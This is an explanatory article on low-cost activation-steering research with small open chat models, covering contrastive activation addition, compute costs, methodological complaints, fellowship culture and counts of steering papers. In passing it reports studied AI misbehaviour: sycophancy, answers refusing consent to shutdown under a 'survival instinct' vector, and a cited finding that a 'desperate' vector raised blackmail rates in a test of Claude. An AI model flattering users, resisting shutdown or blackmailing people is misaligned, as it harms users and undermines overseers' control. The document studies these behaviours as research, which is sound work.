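# Low-cost steering experiments on small open chat models and the quality of the research they produce

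## What a single-GPU steering experiment involves

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its parameters. The experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. For example, adding a good steering vector for refusal makes a chat model turn down more requests, and subtracting it makes the model turn down fewer.

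The standard methods date from 2023, and steering a small model has since become a common first project for students, fellowship participants and academic labs. One graphics card (GPU) and an afternoon are enough. People disagree about whether such low-cost research is sound, and much of the disagreement is about details of the procedure.

### The model and its activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. The computation runs through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B-chat, which many steering experiments use, has 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters, the numbers set by training. It is an open-weight chat model, meaning that it was trained to converse and anyone can download its parameters and run it. Steering needs open weights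 because the experimenter has to read and change intermediate values during the computation, and a closed commercial model normally returns only text.

Llama-2-7B-chat keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. This list is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Because the layers already update the list by addition, an experimenter can add an extra vector in the same way.

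Activations also exist at other points inside a layer, so *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) labels each activation by layer, component and token position. Position matters because attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, lets the last token's activation reflect all the text before it. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this as the reason for building vectors from the last token alone.

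### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that many later studies reuse, usually under the abbreviation CAA. The 2024 conference version has the same title but gives the first author's surname as Rimsky, so Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) is the same paper.

The raw material is a set of multiple-choice questions about one behaviour, each with two answers. One question on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) announces a plan to make the model speak in more slang and asks whether it consents. Answer (A) is yes and answer (B) is no. The experimenter then works through five steps:

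1. Write out each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer.
2. Run both texts through the model and save the residual-stream activation at the answer letter, at some layer L.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over all the pairs.
4. While the model processes a new prompt, add this average, times a multiplier λ, to the residual stream at layer L.
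5. Compare the model's behaviour at several values of λ, including zero.

In symbols, for N questions x with behaviour-matching answers y⁺ and opposite answers y⁻, and with a(·) for the activation at layer L, the steering vector is

v = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

and the intervention replaces an activation h with h + λv. A positive λ should push towards the behaviour and a negative λ away from it.

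The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so the method has the more general name difference-in-means. The calculation does not require pairs. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) builds its vectors from 50 texts that express a concept and 50 that do not. Pairing reduces noise because both texts contain the same question, so its topic, length and wording cancel out in the subtraction, and what remains should mostly concern the behaviour.

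A model's activation at a single answer letter plausibly contains much of what shapes the text after it, even for a behavior like sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Panickssery and colleagues checked this by fixing the model's answer as A or B and letting it continue. The continuation typically justified the fixed answer, even where the model would otherwise have disagreed with the user.

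*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes CAA alongside similar methods. Activation addition uses one pair of prompts and adds the resulting vector at one token position. Inference-time intervention trains a small classifier on each attention head, a sub-unit of attention, to separate true from false answers, then shifts only the most predictive heads. Another method replaces CAA's average of the differences with their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most.

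For step 5, Panickssery and colleagues put 50 held-out questions to the model and recorded the average probability of the behaviour-matching answer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used the logit difference instead:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

If only the two answers count, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−m), so ranking outcomes by m or by probability gives the same order. Tan and colleagues then computed m at seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability, which is negative when the vector moves behaviour in the wrong direction.

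### A worked example

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. The first number follows the behaviour. The second follows the answer letter, and is positive after an A and negative after a B. Four pairs might look like this:

| Pair | Behaviour-matching letter | a(x, y⁺) | a(x, y⁻) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (3, 2) | (1, −2) | (2, 4) |
| 2 | A | (4, 3) | (0, −1) | (4, 4) |
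| 3 | B | (2, −2) | (2, 2) | (0, −4) |
| 4 | B | (3, −1) | (1, 3) | (2, −4) |

The differences sum to (8, 0), and dividing by four gives v = (2, 0). The letter's contribution cancels out, leaving only the behaviour's.

Suppose that on a new question the unsteered activation is (0.5, 1), and the remaining layers produce a logit difference m equal to the activation's first number minus 2. Without steering, m is −1.5, and the model gives the behaviour-matching answer a probability of 18%. Adding v once moves the activation to (2.5, 1), which raises m to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. Subtracting v instead lowers m to −3.5 and the probability to 3%. Each unit of λ changes m by 2, so the steerability on this question is 2.

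The cancellation depended on the mix of letters. Pairs 1 and 2 alone would have given v = (3, 4), which contains more "answer A" than behaviour. Tan and colleagues randomise the letters for this reason. The problem also occurs in real models. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted model activations in two dimensions, the points always separated by letter. They separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers, and for the refusal questions in Llama-2-7B-chat this separation appeared quite suddenly at layer 10.

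Pair 3 contributes nothing to the behaviour direction, but this isn't visible in the average. The same problem can occur with an average over hundreds of real pairs, and no one knows in advance what each of the 4,096 directions represents.

### Why the experiment is cheap, and which part is not

A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 14 GB of the GPU's memory. The activations saved from one token position at all 32 layers for 600 texts take up only about 160 MB. Fine-tuning, which changes the parameters by further training, must also compute and store a correction for each parameter it trains.

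Running text through a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 7×10⁹ parameters, a text of 100 tokens takes 2 × 7×10⁹ × 100 = 1.4×10¹² operations. Three hundred pairs contain 600 texts, which take about 8.4×10¹⁴ operations. A card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second processes them in around eight seconds.

Real runs take somewhat longer. Panickssery and colleagues report about five minutes per vector on one rented NVIDIA L40 card, with 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour. Loading the model and processing texts in small batches probably account for most of the extra time. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two such cards. Tan and colleagues used a single A100 card with 40 GB of memory for all their experiments, which covered 40 datasets and two models.

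Training data can also be cheap. For *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a commercial model write training texts and estimated that 144 examples cost about $0.008.

Multiple-choice testing takes just as little compute, because one pass over the question yields the logits of both answers. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried 22 layers and five multipliers on chat models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, or 110 steered runs per behaviour. With 50 validation questions, that comes to 5,500 short passes, which would take a minute or two by the same arithmetic.

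Experiments that evaluate free-form text take more computation. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass that reads all 14 GB of parameters from memory, so an answer of 128 tokens takes 128 passes in sequence. An LLM judge, which is a second language model with written instructions for rating, usually then scores the answer. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used 10 instructions and 14 multipliers, which gives 140 answers of up to 128 tokens. Each answer received three ratings (presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency), for a total of 420 ratings for one method at one layer. They did this for 500 concepts.

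Hundia and colleagues used 32 validation prompts per behaviour in their free-form experiments, so their full grid required generating and scoring 3,520 complete responses.

This gives researchers on a small budget a reason to test only with multiple choice, and Wehner and colleagues note that many studies rely on benchmarks with mostly short answers. But multiple-choice results may not carry over to free-form text. Hundia and colleagues could predict which individual multiple-choice items would respond to steering, at least for behaviours with well-separated activations, but the same prediction was inconsistent across behaviours and models in free-form text.

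### What the experimenter chooses

The recipe leaves open the layer, the multiplier, the token positions, the dataset, the metric and the example outputs to print. Here is how three studies settled most of these for their multiple-choice tests:

| Choice | Panickssery and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Hundia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2-7B-chat and 13B-chat | Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B |
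| Pairs per vector | 290 to 1,000 | about 400 for most datasets | 300 |
| Layer | 13 for the 7B model, after a sweep | 13 (Llama) and 21 (Qwen), after a sweep | best of layers 10 to 31, per behaviour |
| Positions for adding v | all after the user's prompt | last token | the bracket before the answer letter |
| Multipliers | −1 and 1 | −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 |
| Metric | probability of the matching answer | logit difference | accuracy |

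The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. In Llama-2-7B-chat it peaks around layer 13, and when Panickssery and colleagues applied the layer-13 vector at other layers, the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They chose the layer using the same 50 held-out questions on which they reported results. This inflates the results, though probably not by much, since the best layer was similar for all the behaviours. Tan and colleagues and Hundia and colleagues each chose the layer on a separate validation set.

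Hundia and colleagues shorten the search for the best layer by first ranking the layers by how well the training activations separate along v. This takes almost no compute because the activations are already on disk. Their measure, d′, is the distance between the average projections of the positive and negative activations, divided by a pooled standard deviation. In the worked example, the averages are 3 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, so d′ = 2/√0.5, or about 2.8. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs instead of 110 and recovered a median of 97% of the best layer's improvement.

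Multipliers are hard to compare between papers because the size of the change at λ = 1 depends on the length of v. Panickssery and colleagues rescale their vectors to a common length across behaviours, while Hundia and colleagues use the raw average. Large multipliers also reduce the quality of the text. Panickssery and colleagues capped theirs after GPT-4 and human readers noticed the decline, and Wu and colleagues found that answers followed the instruction less well as the multiplier grew, whatever the steering method.

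Free-form training texts have no answer letter, so the experimenter must also decide where to read the activations. Hundia and colleagues compare the average of the activations over the whole response, those at the last token of the response, and those at the last token before the response begins.

The dataset determines what "positive" means for a steering vector, and this can be the opposite of what the vector's name suggests. In an example from Panickssery and colleagues, adding the "survival instinct" vector produces answers that accept being unplugged, and subtracting it produces answers that refuse consent. This is the expected result, because their instructions to the judge give the top score to acceptance of shutdown.

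Whether a vector appears to work can depend on the metric. On the multiple-choice questions, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability that Llama-2-7B-chat gave the sycophantic answer from 0.69 to 0.62. When GPT-4 rated the sycophancy of free-form answers from 0 to 10, the same vector raised the average rating from 0.58 to 1.26. Panickssery and colleagues write that CAA steers all seven behaviours consistently in multiple choice. This is true when adding the vector is compared with subtracting it (0.62 against 0.54 for sycophancy), but not for sycophancy or myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now) when the steered model is compared with the unsteered one.

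The best-known example output from the same paper is a reply to a user who proposes eating only dessert. The model calls this a great idea when the sycophancy vector is added and recommends a balanced diet when it is subtracted. The multipliers are 2 and −2, twice those used in the multiple-choice tests. The example doesn't include the unsteered answer, so readers can't tell how much of the contrast comes from adding the vector and how much from subtracting it. The authors report that they sampled many steered answers and saw a consistent change.

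### Four complaints

These freedoms lead to four complaints about steering research. One is that the effects are unreliable. Tan and colleagues found that a vector with the right average effect can still shift the model's behavior in the wrong direction on many inputs. Earlier papers had reported only averages.

Another complaint is cherry-picking. Researchers can easily find one striking pair of outputs among hundreds, or one behaviour that happens to steer well. Wehner and colleagues call the wider pattern survivorship bias, because papers that propose a method rarely include concepts on which it fails.

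Weak baselines are another concern. The obvious alternative to steering is to tell the model how to behave, which works better when more effort goes into the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues compared CAA with system prompts of about a sentence, and they acknowledge that better prompts might have achieved more. Wu and colleagues had a language model write the prompts and found that prompting beat every steering method they tested on average.

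The last complaint is failure to replicate, where a result disappears when someone else changes the model, the questions or the wording. Wehner and colleagues observe that neutral evaluations often reveal weaknesses that were not obvious from the original paper. Of 87 papers from before September 2024, they count only three whose main aim was to evaluate existing methods. Some findings do replicate. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer sweep on Llama-2-7B-chat with a much wider set of behaviours, they again selected layer 13.

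## Guides, fellowships and tools that made steering a common first project

Researchers were already steering language models by changing their activations before 2023, but each new target required a training run. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to 2020, when Dathathri and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each attribute they wanted and used it to push the activations while the model wrote. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues found vectors that made a model reproduce chosen sentences almost exactly, but they had to run gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train models, for each new vector. In 2023 several groups replaced most of this training with averages and subtraction.

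### The founding papers

Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which gets a steering vector from a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". They began with GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and no training in conversation. They mainly claimed that a vector could control the topic or sentiment of the output while leaving the model's general knowledge almost intact. In the best-known case, a "wedding" vector added at the best layer put wedding-related words into more than 90% of completions, up from about 2%. For other topics, GPT-3.5 rated 100 completions each and scored the steered text 5 to 20% more relevant to the target, except with the "art" vector. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but weddings seem to have been an unusually good case.

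The paper is also an early example of cheap research. The team used one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They found most of their prompt pairs in minutes, and the first author got several striking results in the first hour of using the technique. Activation addition only runs the model forwards, so it works on any machine that can run the model, and the team thought that even non-technical users could benefit from the rapid feedback. Writing a paper took longer. Co-author Gavin Leech logs 190 contribution hours on *Activation Addition* (2023), the paper's original version.

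Steering demonstrations were cherry-picked from the beginning, but the first team, Turner and colleagues, told readers how they chose their examples. They tried various prompt pairs until some worked, generated three completions for each demonstration, and printed the one they found most compelling. Of 12 vectors that they thought showed a distinct ability, they left out one because its first three completions were unimpressive. They also published failures, such as an hour spent trying without success to find a vector that made GPT-2-XL talk in French. To check that their unusual sampling settings weren't responsible for the results, they had an outside researcher choose settings for the unsteered model without knowing theirs, and then reran the demonstrations.

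Two other methods from 2023 targeted particular concepts. Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed inference-time intervention to make models more truthful. According to Panickssery and colleagues, it improved truthfulness on adversarial benchmarks with little loss of fluency and needed less data than the alternatives. Andy Zou and colleagues published a wider collection of techniques called representation engineering. They claimed that researchers can locate and extract a model's internal representations of high-level concepts such as honesty and emotions, and they also tested the difference-in-means calculation.

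### Llama 2 and the summer of 2023

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It included chat versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. A steering experiment on GPT-2-XL could change the subject of a text, but behaviours such as refusing a request are found in models trained this way. Anyone could download Llama 2 Chat and study those behaviours.

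Nina Panickssery was using the new models within weeks. Five posts linked to her post *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* in August 2023, the first on 9 August. She made a steering vector by averaging the differences in activations between 5,000 pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers at layer 29 of the base model, Llama-2-7B. She then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Adding the vector made the answers less truthful, and subtracting it made them more truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the model predicted seven years of bad luck with the vector added, but with the vector subtracted it answered that you will break the mirror. Her table of examples, like the dessert example in the later paper, has no unsteered answers.

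Each of these vectors took about 30 minutes on one A100, or 0.36 seconds per pair, and she gave this time as her reason for not trying more data. The CAA paper's five minutes for up to 1,000 pairs comes to about 0.3 seconds per pair, so most of the later speed-up came from using fewer pairs.

The post listed next steps at the end, including testing models trained with RLHF and larger models such as the 13B version. The CAA paper of December 2023 did both. It also claimed that the method works across seven behaviours, adds to the effect of prompting and fine-tuning, and barely reduces general ability. Its TruthfulQA result was less impressive than the post's, since subtracting the sycophancy vector from a chat model improved the score only slightly.

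Alex Turner, a co-author, announced the results in bolder terms, writing that CAA generalises better than fine-tuning and "stacks additively" with it. In the paper, CAA steered further than fine-tuning alone in both directions for only three of the seven behaviours. Turner also noted that CAA adds no computation when the model runs, because adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a bias term, a constant that a layer already adds. Newcomers who read the announcement would have seen a method that apparently outperformed fine-tuning and needed no extra computation at run time.

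CAA came out of MATS (originally ML Alignment Theory Scholars), a fellowship that pairs people with an AI safety researcher for a few months. Panickssery wrote the earlier post in the summer 2023 cohort, and her mentor, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, is a co-author of the paper. The paper thanks MATS in its acknowledgements but doesn't list it as an affiliation, so a count based on affiliations would miss it. Activation addition has a weaker connection to MATS through one of its seven authors, Ulisse Mini, who gives it as his affiliation. In 2024 another MATS project reported that a single direction mediates refusal in many chat models.

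### An invitation to try everything

The researcher Alice Rigg published *Open Problems in Activation Engineering*, a list of 29 numbered questions and suggestions, explicitly to recruit people to the field. Rigg calls the list "an exercise in field building" and proposes to "throw a million darts and see what sticks".

The list has no date, but its announcement on the forum LessWrong is from 24 July 2023, less than a week after Llama 2 came out. Rigg already mentions people working on support for the new model. One item is the question of whether averaging many prompts into a single direction ever works, which the CAA paper answered in December.

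Some of the suggestions are playful. The first is to pick a behaviour that would be "cool or fun to observe", and the next is to make the model talk like a pirate. Others are serious research questions, such as whether a vector steers reliably across many different inputs, which Tan and colleagues tested a year later. Rigg also proposes checking steered models on 100 questions from various capability datasets and finding a better measure of success than counting wedding words. But none of the suggestions is to test whether steering works better than simply prompting the model.

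### What beginners learn to do

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than 30 papers in MATS, offers beginners a more structured route. He considers mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, unusually easy to learn alone because it needs little compute and gives quick feedback. As of September 2025, he recommended spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Beginners would then move on to longer projects, working in sprints of one or two weeks and deciding after each whether to continue.

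Nanda's syllabus lists steering vectors as nice to have, and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and sparse autoencoders as essential. But to get beginners comfortable with running experiments, he sets them the exercise of building a steering vector for happiness.

A language model first writes 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. The learner builds a difference-in-means vector from them at a middle layer of a small model such as GPT-2 Small, then adds the vector while the model answers some test prompts. Another language model rates how happy the answers seem, and the rating should go up. Nanda advises leaving the first token of each prompt out of the average, because its activations are often abnormally large, and trying many multipliers, because the model's behaviour varies a lot between them.

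This exercise is a small version of the full experiment in the previous section, including the LLM judge. It has no control condition, so a learner who sees the score rise can't tell whether a random vector of the same length would also have raised it, or whether an instruction to be cheerful would have raised it more. This hardly matters for coding practice. But if the learner replaces happiness with a less familiar trait and GPT-2 Small with a recent chat model, the result starts to resemble a paper, and the missing comparisons become a problem.

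Nanda tells beginners to assume by default that their research is false, and he would rather see a well-analysed negative result than a badly supported positive one. He also encourages them to publish. He thinks people overestimate the bar for preprints and for workshops (smaller meetings attached to the main machine learning conferences), and that anything cool learned in a project is worth writing up. The advice to publish is much easier to follow than the advice to be sceptical, because beginners may not know which checks their work is missing.

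### Courses and software

Nanda sends beginners to ARENA, a coding course where they build a simple transformer, the standard type of language model, from scratch. They learn where the residual stream is and how each layer adds to it, which is most of what they need to know to write a steering experiment.

Turner and colleagues used TransformerLens, a software library that Nanda wrote with Joseph Bloom. It lets a user attach a hook, a short function that runs whenever the model's computation reaches a chosen point. One hook can save the residual stream at layer 13 to build a steering vector, and another can add the vector there later. Panickssery and colleagues instead loaded Llama 2 with the general-purpose Transformers library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and changed the model in PyTorch. They published their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so a student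 can start with a working experiment and replace the dataset.

### Why the models are open

Steering needs access to activations, which commercial interfaces generally don't expose. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader argument for open weights by examining which kinds of conclusion researchers can draw from a closed model. A closed model is enough to show that some system can do a certain thing, but it is never enough for conclusions about internal mechanisms. An open-weight model is sometimes enough for those, depending on whether the question also requires the training data or code.

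Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems with closed models. The most obvious is that companies withhold information researchers need. The output also comes from an entire product, with hidden instructions and filters, so outsiders can't tell what the language model itself contributed. Finally, companies update and retire their models, sometimes without notice. The paper cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Both GPT-3.5 versions in that comparison are now unavailable, so nobody can repeat it.

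Small steering studies on open models are easier to check because other researchers can use the same model. Anyone with a copy of Llama-2-7B-chat has the model that Panickssery steered in 2023, so Tan and colleagues could check the choice of layer 13. However, many of these studies depend on closed models for scoring. GPT-4 rated the free-form answers in the CAA paper, and a later version might rate the same answers differently. Turner and colleagues measured fluency with one OpenAI model, but their comparison includes scores for a competing method from an earlier model that OpenAI has since discontinued.

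Researchers used these small models because their weights were available, but the results may not carry over to larger models.

### Short programmes and the value of a finished project

Fellowships also limit what a newcomer can attempt. In August 2025 Nanda asked applicants to his MATS group to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they chose, with up to two more hours for a summary. About 32 applicants would get five paid weeks online, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight would continue to a 12-week in-person stage, where each pair would write a paper.

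Steering fits this schedule well. Testing a vector across layers and multipliers with multiple-choice questions takes minutes, so an applicant can find that it doesn't work, change the dataset and try again several times in one day. Projects that require training a large model leave time for few such retries. The outcome also matters outside the programme, because Nanda tells newcomers that public research is their best credential for a job, a PhD place or a mentor.

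The evidence that people choose steering because it produces a credential quickly is circumstantial. Nanda wants applicants to present a hypothesis with evidence for and against it. He is fairly neutral about techniques and doesn't ask for steering projects. *Sycophancy Steering*, a write-up on a reasoning model, has a code repository named "MATS_Project". The name suggests an application project, but the author doesn't describe it as one.

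People who explain why they work on steering mostly give reasons other than quick publication, though people rarely mention that motive even when they have it. In the January 2024 blog post *Starting up this blog again (MATS)*, a scholar about to begin the programme planned to study how CAA vectors work and perhaps to build steering into popular chatbot interfaces, partly "to get more people interested in improving activation adding". The post also praises interpretability research for its short feedback loops, which are convenient but also help researchers learn faster. Panickssery wrote that she hoped to understand dishonesty in language models.

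The case for limited compute is similar. Most of these papers report modest hardware, which could mean that the researchers had no access to a large cluster or that they didn't need one.

### The same format in 2026

People still run this experiment, although the models that popularised it have fallen out of use. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gives the usual history of the method, from activation addition to CAA. It describes CAA as the standard mitigation for sycophancy and compares it with ready-made persona vectors on two instruction-tuned models.

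Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, shows how little hardware a project can still use. Jihoon Jeong, the only author, works at a Korean research university and an organisation called ModuLabs, and did everything on one consumer graphics card with 12 GB of memory. The hardware in this line of work has hardly grown:

| Study | Models steered | Card |
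|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2-XL (1.5B) at first | RTX A5000, 24 GB |
| *Reducing sycophancy*, 2023 | Llama-2-7B | A100 |
| Panickssery and colleagues, 2023 | Llama-2-7B-chat and 13B-chat | L40 |
| Tan and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | A100, 40 GB |
| Jeong, 2026 | nine models, 124M to 3B | RTX 4070 Ti, 12 GB |

Jeong started from a study of Claude, Anthropic's closed model. By his account, Anthropic's researchers had found vectors for 171 emotions, and adding the one for "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 72%. Outsiders can't repeat this on Claude, so Jeong looked for 20 of the emotions in small open models.

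Jeong built the emotion vectors in two ways. In one, the model wrote ten stories for each emotion, and he recorded activations halfway through each story. In the other, the model only read three prepared passages per emotion. Each vector was the average activation for that emotion minus the average for neutral text. He then added the vectors at every layer while the models wrote. An independent emotion classifier detected the expected shift in 37 of 40 comparisons.

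Jeong chose models that TransformerLens supports. He stopped at 3 billion parameters because the library couldn't use quantised (compressed) weights on his hardware, and an uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model would not have fitted on his graphics card.

Stronger steering often made the text incoherent. Jeong measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text poorly. Between the lowest and highest steering strengths, perplexity for the base version of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 15 to 1,870, which indicates gibberish. The two Gemma-3 models fell into repeating words. Jeong classified only three of the nine models, GPT-2 and the two versions of Gemma-2, as staying coherent. The Qwen models sometimes switched to Chinese words that suited the emotion.

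Some of Jeong's conclusions are much broader than the experiments behind them. His abstract describes emotion vectors as most distinct at middle layers regardless of architecture, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, but he reports comparing only four layers of one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, which isn't among the nine he steered.

The statistics have a similar problem. To show that written stories separate the emotions better than prepared passages do, Jeong recomputed the separation in SmolLM2 ten times, leaving out one story each time, and three times leaving out one passage. He reports p = 0.007 for the difference, the smallest two-sided value a rank test on groups of ten and three can produce, because only 2 of the 286 possible arrangements separate the groups completely. The test also assumes independent measurements, but each of the ten values reuses nine of the same ten stories, so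 they are bound to be nearly identical. This also explains his effect size of 107.5 standard deviations, when 0.8 usually counts as large. The better evidence is that the story method gave clearer separation in all seven models where he could compare the two.

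## How many steering papers there are, and what the counts can show

Two research groups have counted steering papers. Wehner and colleagues read each paper individually and covered work up to August 2024. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, searched conference abstracts for the word "steer" up to the end of 2025. They found that steering grew several times faster than machine learning as a whole. Neither count measures how good the papers are, so the growth is not evidence of falling standards.

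### The 87 papers in the survey

Wehner and colleagues searched for papers that cite three founding papers, on activation addition, inference-time intervention and representation engineering. They also searched by keyword and followed up references. To qualify, a paper had to locate a concept inside an already trained language model and then change the model's internal representations to control its behaviour. This covers more than adding a vector to the residual stream, because methods that do this by editing parameters also qualify.

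The survey's statistics cover 87 papers from before 31 August 2024. The survey as a whole draws on more than 130, including later papers, which it doesn't claim to cover completely. It shows growth in a line chart without printed values and remarks that more than 100 papers had come out within a year.

Academics wrote 58 of the 87 papers alone and 19 with co-authors from industry. Industry researchers wrote 8 alone, and the remaining two are unaccounted for. The categories don't include fellowships or independent researchers, so they don't show how many authors were newcomers.

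Most of the experiments are as small as those described so far. Most of the models have 3 to 10 billion parameters, and the most popular are Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with their instruction-tuned versions. Most papers use vectors built from 100 to 1,000 examples. Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet is the only one that steers a leading closed model.

Chat models are less common in the survey than the fame of Llama-2-7B-chat suggests. Only 65 of the 229 experiments (28%) used models with preference training such as RLHF. Some of the other 164 may still have used models that can hold a conversation, since developers can train a model on example dialogues without RLHF.

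The survey found 24 papers that compare steering with prompting and 25 that compare it with fine-tuning, although its table adds up to 25 and 26. It doesn't state how many papers the team checked. About 28% compared steering with prompting if the team checked only the 87, and about 18% if it checked all 130 or so. Either way, most papers didn't compare steering with prompting, the obvious alternative. Some had less reason to, such as those that steer a model mainly to learn how it represents a concept.

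Steering controlled the target behaviour better in 18 of the comparisons with prompting and in 18 of those with fine-tuning. Wehner and colleagues warn that these counts overstate steering's advantage, because most of the comparisons come from papers about steering. Researchers who propose a method can tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with, or leave out a comparison in which it does worse.

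They also found that only 35% of papers report how steering affects the model's general capabilities. This is better evidence of a weakness than a count of papers, because it shows what researchers left out of their experiments.

### Counts that run to 2025

Ostermann and colleagues collected abstracts from the main computational linguistics conferences and from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They counted an abstract as being about steering if it contained "steer" and, for NeurIPS, also "LLM" or "language", to exclude work on other kinds of model. They ran similar keyword searches for prompting, fine-tuning and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (forms such as LoRA that need less compute), so the topics' growth rates can be compared.

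The table below adds together the counts for the two groups of conferences. Its last row gives the number of submissions to the NeurIPS main track. The 2020 figure comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and the later ones come from Goldman (2026), *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*.

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2023 |
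|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering abstracts | 3 | 28 | 71 | 188 | 6.7 times |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning abstracts | 7 | 111 | 187 | 246 | 2.2 times |
| Fine-tuning abstracts | 91 | 345 | 555 | 659 | 1.9 times |
| Prompting abstracts | 9 | 764 | 1,313 | 1,795 | 2.3 times |
| NeurIPS submissions | 9,467 | 12,343 | 15,671 | 21,575 | 1.7 times |

Steering research has grown faster than the field around it. At NeurIPS alone, the number of steering abstracts rose from 6 in 2023 to 60 in 2025. But it is still a small topic. Those 60 abstracts were roughly 1% of the about 5,300 main-track papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025, and across all these conferences there were almost ten abstracts on prompting for every one on steering.

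Fast growth from a low starting point isn't unusual for a new method either. Prompting went from 37 abstracts in 2021 to 764 in 2023, a twentyfold increase.

The keyword matched 17 abstracts in 2022, before the averaging methods of 2023, and many of those abstracts presumably use "steer" in its everyday sense, as in steering a conversation. It also misses papers that use only other terms, such as "representation engineering". The count excludes ICML and ICLR, two other major machine learning conferences, so it omits *AXBENCH*, which appeared at ICML.

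Nobody seems to have extended the survey's closer reading to papers published after August 2024, so it is unknown whether a larger share of recent papers compare steering with prompting.

The survey's count of three evaluation papers is out of date, because several benchmarks have come out since. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists *AXBENCH*, SteerEval (several behavioural domains) and CLaS-Bench (32 languages), but still calls evaluation fragmented because each benchmark covers only some of the relevant properties. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), another new benchmark, says that the literature focuses mainly on building steering signals and that how to evaluate their practical reliability is still an open question.

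### Growth elsewhere, and the Algoverse report

Other areas of AI have grown too. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports 16,092 submissions to CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. That is 24% more than in 2025 and more than double the number five years earlier.

In December 2025 the Guardian reported academics' complaints about the quality of AI research papers. Much of the attention went to Kevin Zhu, a recent UC Berkeley graduate who claimed to have published 113 AI papers that year. Landymore, summarising the Guardian's report in *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*, writes that 89 of them were being presented at NeurIPS that week. Zhu runs Algoverse, which charges school and university students $3,325 for a 12-week online research course and expects them to submit work to AI conferences.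 Many of the students are his co-authors.

Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster" and said Zhu could not have contributed meaningfully to them. Zhu told the Guardian that he reviews the methods and reads full drafts. He neither confirmed nor denied that his teams write papers with AI, but said they sometimes use language models to copy-edit or improve clarity.

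Landymore's report is about AI papers in general and names no steering papers among the 113, so it isn't evidence about steering. It is also weak evidence about rigour, because Farid's argument is mostly about how many papers one person can read and supervise, and an outsider can't judge an experiment from that. One company also can't account for much of the growth, since even if all 89 papers were in the main track, they would be 0.4% of the 21,575 submissions.

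### A comparison with explainability research

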